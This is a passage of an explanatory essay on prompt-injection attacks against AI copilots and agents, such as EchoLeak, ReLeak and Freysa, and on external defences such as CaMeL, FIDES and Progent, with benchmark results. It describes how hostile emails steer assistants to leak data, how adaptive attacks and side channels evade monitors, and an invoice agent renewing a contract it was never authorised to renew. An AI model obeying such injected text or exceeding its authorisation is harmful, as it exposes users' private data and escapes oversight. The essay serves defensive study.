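Security researchers developed EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, and reported them before publication. Cato knew of no customers harmed by ReLeak. These attacks do not show how often criminals try such routes.

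The survey by Brodt and colleagues mixes laboratory studies with incidents, and its clearest case of lost money is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 someone obtained $47,000 from it using persuasive techniques such as posing as an administrator. But Freysa was a public contest whose organisers had invited people to talk the agent into paying out. The attacker also wrote to the agent directly, so the case provides little evidence about emails that hijack an office copilot. It does confirm that people will put effort into an injection when they can make money from it.

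The absence of known victims is reassuring only if victims would be likely to find out. A leak of this kind looks like ordinary use in the company's access log. Varonis found that monitoring software on the user's computer would not detect Reprompt's later instructions, because they came from the attacker's server. Suppose that only 1% of such thefts ever became public. Even after 100 independent thefts, the chance of having heard of none would be

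$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

There are also reasons to think such thefts have been uncommon. Phishing and stolen passwords are established methods that also work against companies without a copilot. EchoLeak took a specialist team about three months, and Microsoft stopped it everywhere with one patch on its servers. Cato's use of AI agents weakens this argument, since it reduces the skilled work needed to find the next route.

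Every one of these flaws was open for a time before it was patched. Reprompt still worked for about five months after Varonis reported it, and ReLeak's method of sending data out through images for about three. Anyone who found the same route independently could have used it then or earlier. Microsoft is best placed to check whether anyone did, because the requests to outside servers passed through its own services in SearchLeak and all three ReLeak attacks, and it may still have the logs.

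## What limits enforced outside the model can and cannot prevent

Microsoft closed each route for getting data out of Copilot after researchers found it. A more general approach is to assume that some injections will succeed, and to use ordinary software to control which of the model's requests are carried out. The assumption still holds for the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacking agents that shared notes could inject even the most robust of them.

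Microsoft's rule of thumb for developers is that anything an assistant can do for its user, it can also do because of a mistake or an injection. The employee's copilot can email documents because she sometimes wants it to. When the stranger's email makes the model request the same action, her data is safe only if the software blocks it.

### Monitors, privileges and labels

Narisetty and colleagues trace this approach to 1970s security research on reference monitors, which are fixed software that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. In 1972, J. P. Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor: it must check every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The first requirement was not met on ReLeak's route through Bing, because nothing checked the request that Bing passed on.

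Least privilege, a principle from 1975, means giving a program only the rights it needs for its current task. Per-user segregation limits a copilot to the employee's rights, which include sending email. Least privilege would also remove the right to send email while the copilot answers a question about leave.

Information-flow labels record who may read a piece of data and who may have written it. Software copies the labels to anything derived from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for combining them. If two texts have permitted readers $S_1$ and $S_2$ and possible authors $W_1$ and $W_2$, anything based on both has the labels

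$$S=S_1\cap S_2,\qquad W=W_1\cup W_2$$

Suppose the copilot drafts a reply to the stranger using the leave policy. All staff may read the policy, but only the employee and the stranger may read the email, so only the employee may read the draft. The draft's possible authors are the personnel department and the stranger. Before sending anything, the software can check that every recipient is allowed to read it. It can also refuse any consequential action that untrusted text has influenced.

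David C's proposal would have prevented the policy and the email from sharing a context window. Labels let the copilot use them together but restrict what happens to the result.

### Two models instead of one

Labels are hard to use with a single model. A language model mixes everything in its context window, so once the model has read a stranger's email, the software has to treat all its later output as possibly influenced by the stranger. The copilot could then do very little for the rest of the session.

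In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller sits between them.

If the employee requests a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model sends a command to summarize that variable. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as a second variable and displays it to the employee. An instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it. The quarantined model may pass output directly to the privileged model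 only in a form that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a security flaw in it. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. A hostile sentence in the notes can make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to that address.

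### The stranger's email under CaMeL

DeepMind's own design, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking data as well as protecting the plan. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the untrusted data. A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time.

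The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". DeepMind calls the tags capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities were references that gave their holder access to a file.

Suppose the stranger's email asks a question about unused leave, and the employee asks the copilot to answer it using the company's leave policy. The email also contains hidden instructions to include the salary sheet and send the reply to a second address.

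| Step in the plan | What the hostile email can change |
|---|---|
| Fetch the stranger's latest email | Nothing, because the plan already exists |
| Fetch the leave policy | Nothing, and no step fetches the salary sheet |
| Have the quarantined model draft a reply from both | The wording of the reply |
| Take the recipient from the mail system's record of the sender | Nothing, if the mail system has verified the sender |
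| Check the tags and send the reply | Nothing in the check, but the policy is for staff only, so the software asks the employee to approve |

The salary sheet stays safe because the quarantined model cannot search for it. If the plan had taken the address from the body of the email, its tag would have shown that it came from the stranger, and a rule requiring a trusted recipient would have blocked the message.

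The email can still make the draft wrong. It could cause the quarantined model to write that the company pays out all unused leave, and the employee might approve the reply without noticing.

A vaguer request gives the stranger more influence. If the employee says only "deal with this email", the request doesn't specify which document to fetch, so the privileged model might write a plan in which the quarantined model supplies the search terms. The stranger could then use the email to steer the search to the salary sheet. The sheet's tag would still show that the stranger isn't allowed to read it, so the software would either block the reply or ask the employee before sending it.

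### FIDES and hidden variables

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model read some results and adjust its plan as it works. FIDES labels each result. If adding a result would make the context window less trusted or more confidential, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. Other results go straight into the context window.

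The planner can also query a quarantined model about hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. For example, a user may want the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The quarantined model first returns yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. A second query puts the date and participants into a variable, which the software passes to the calendar. A hostile email could cause a false entry, but a yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction to forward files.

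Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant carried out 152 injections without label checks and none with them. FIDES with label checks also carried out none. Hiding text without enforcing the labels let 21 injections through.

These checks made the assistants less useful even when nobody was attacking:

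| Tasks completed | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. In the travel tasks, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised FIDES from 41% to 68%. The rest came from the policy, because many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which the checks forbid.

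### Progent's rules for each tool call

A company may not want to rebuild its assistant around two models. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a monitor between an existing assistant and its tools. A policy lists the tool calls the assistant may make and the inputs it may use, and the monitor blocks any call that matches no rule in the policy.

In one example, a user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list's tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the assistant needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. After the assistant looks up the user's Slack name, the policy allows posts only to that recipient. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but the attempt fails because no rule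 allows the assistant to send email.

A language model writes the policy and proposes the changes, and an injection could fool that model too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

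Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the changes did.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. In these tests, the researchers had the software approve every policy change, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. A policy written from the user's request alone and never updated cut the share on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from limiting the assistant to its task at the start.

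Progent checks the inputs to a tool but does not track where they came from. If the policy lets the assistant post any text to a shared channel, an attacker can use an injection to control what it posts. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks, which stay within the task's privileges, as out of scope.

### Attacks aimed at the monitors

Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's published results, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and stopped every injection of the kind it covers. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. But the attacks used to test CaMeL, FIDES and Progent came mostly from fixed collections. Filters had also done well on such collections before adaptive attacks broke them.

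In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then targeted the model that updates the policy with an injection that presented the hostile action as a routine step the user had already authorised. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

That result is weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. The researchers tried only one template, and its milder wording may have made the assistant itself less likely to obey. The office tasks provided no further evidence, because the small model ignored every injection in them even without Progent. Under attack, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the assistant needed about 15 times as many model calls.

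*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Its attacking program starts from known injections. In each of six rounds, it uses a language model to work out why each injection succeeded or failed, then writes a new version. The only feedback it gets is whether an injection worked, much as a real attacker would see whether a payment arrived. The table shows the results for two of the five models on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. "Completed" means tasks finished when there was no attack.

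| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | GPT-4o-mini: completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| PIGuard (filters incoming text) | 28.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| DRIFT (restricts tool calls, with a model as judge) | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| ROPE (traces sensitive inputs back to the user) | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
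| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, so adapting the attacks to it made a large difference, while adapting them to Progent and CaMeL made almost none. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so the small gaps between the last four defences on GPT-5.4-mini mean little. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than in its developers' own tests, probably because small models are worse at writing a complete plan in code.

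Usefulness fell further on a harder set of programming, shopping and everyday tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 6.7% of them, compared with 46.7% for the undefended assistant, and attacks still succeeded 12.7% of the time. ROPE did much better, completing 43.3% of the tasks with attacks succeeding 2.9% of the time, but Ma and some of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

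The researchers also sorted the user tasks by how much each request left open. Some requests gave every detail, such as a new postal address. Others named the action but left details to a file, such as "pay the bill in this document". The vaguest told the assistant to do whatever was on a to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully detailed requests, 31.1% of those that left details to a file, and 54.2% of those with the vaguest requests.

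Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly avoided this pattern, although attacks succeeded against Progent in five of the 24 vaguest cases when the assistant ran on a DeepSeek model. For many vague requests, Progent and DRIFT had not determined what the user wanted and allowed the assistant only to read, which blocked the user's action as well as the attacker's.

These are the best results so far for limits outside the model, but the attacker had a small budget and did not know which defence it faced. Someone who knew the exact policy could look for harmful actions that the policy allows.

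### Simpler limits

A company can reduce its risk without building an interpreter. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an assistant working without supervision may do at most two of these things in one session:

- process untrusted input
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate externally.

The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, since it also covers harm that involves no theft, such as deleting files.

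The employee's copilot does all three. The company could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, but it would ignore new customers as well as the stranger. Removing its access to private data would defeat its purpose. The remaining option is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after the employee has checked them. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses do not fit the rule, such as an assistant that works in the background when nobody is available to approve its actions.

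Limits on outgoing traffic can help even after the model has read private data. In 2023 Willison advised developers to allow links and images only if they point to approved sites that would not forward data. ReLeak sent data out through approved Microsoft services that did forward it. Meta suggests a stricter rule for a travel assistant: it may open only addresses returned by a trusted source, never ones it has composed itself. Under this rule, an injection could not make the assistant add a salary to a web address and open it, regardless of which service forwarded the request.

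Such a rule also has to cover replies to the user, because in EchoLeak the data leaked through an image in a reply. Costa and colleagues treat these replies as harmless by default, though developers can have the software check them.

Narrow credentials apply least privilege in each system the assistant uses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to issue short-lived credentials, each limited to one task and one resource, and to have the resource check them again. The assistant cannot use a credential that covers only the leave policy to open the salary sheet, whatever the model requests.

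OpenAI also gives an example that such limits could miss. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to renew a contract. OpenAI recommends independent approval for such new commitments.

User confirmation is the usual fallback in all these designs, but approval fatigue weakens it. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Meta warns of users who confirm blindly. The evidence for this is mostly argument and anecdote. Willison's example is the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, not an approval request from an assistant.

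Doubts about user confirmation are reasonable because hostile requests can be rare. An employee who receives 20 confirmation requests each working day sees about 5,000 a year, and if one is hostile, she has to notice it among 4,999 harmless ones. Asking less often, as Progent does at 6%, makes the hostile request easier to notice. Confirmation also works better as an extra barrier than as the only one. In Progent's tests, attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time even when the user approved everything, because an injection had to manipulate both the assistant and the model that updates the policy.

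### What still gets through

All of these designs control a copilot's actions much better than its text. A hostile email can still make a copilot misstate the leave policy, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent such harms. False text can also lead the user to act. Willison describes an injection that makes the assistant print private data in a scrambled form and tell the user to paste it into a website to see an amusing picture. A monitor inside the assistant would not see the user paste the data.

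Side channels leak information through what a program does. Suppose a plan opens an outside web page only if a salary exceeds $50,000. The request doesn't include the salary, but the page's owner learns whether it exceeds $50,000 from whether the request arrives. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side-channel leaks in their own system, one of which used errors the attacker triggered. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the choice of Python, whose error handling and flexible data types make it hard to prove where information can flow.

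FIDES has a similar gap, because its guarantee covers the data in each tool call but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls. An observation with $k$ possible outcomes reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no signal reveals at most one. Seventeen such signals can distinguish $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ values, enough to identify any salary below \$131,072 to the dollar. Blocking every such signal would mean forbidding almost all visible actions after the assistant has read something private.

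Labels also give no protection when they are wrong. All of these systems normally trust the user's input, so text that an employee pastes from a website is trusted as if she had written it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. The problem grows when agents pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines how an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to the next. If the label is not passed along with it, the second agent has no record that the text is untrusted.

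The hardest cases are those in which the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. An employee who asks her copilot to add meetings from her email to her calendar has authorised anyone who emails her to create calendar entries. Software can restrict the effect to one entry with a date and a list of guests, but it cannot distinguish a real meeting from an invented one. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area. Nobody has a general account of which such tasks an assistant can do safely.

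### Whether the lost usefulness is acceptable

Eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft argue that it is worth limiting what an assistant can do to stop strangers from controlling it. Their designs deliberately prevent an assistant from taking on arbitrary tasks, according to Willison's (2025) summary in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Willison himself argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is a failure in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

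The argument against such limits is that people buy a copilot to handle work they have not spelled out. Shi and colleagues argue that asking the user about every security decision would cancel the benefit of having an assistant. Progent's 6.7% success rate on the harder tasks supports this objection, since few companies would keep a product that failed so often. Employees might also switch to an unapproved assistant with no such limits.

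Better models should recover some of the usefulness lost to strict limits by reducing failures caused by poor planning, as o1 did for FIDES, but they will not help with tasks that the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues found that in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the assistant read. Strict limits therefore seem practical for routine office requests, provided that real requests are as clear as the benchmark's. They reduce usefulness much more when the instructions are in the documents, which is also when an injection is most dangerous.

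Vendors have begun to offer these limits to developers. In May, Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building assistants, and announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public, private or tied to one user's identity, and Microsoft says it checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs. In the same announcement, Microsoft says most agents in use rely on a defensive system prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions.

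The Agent Framework is a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was still open to ReLeak months after this release.
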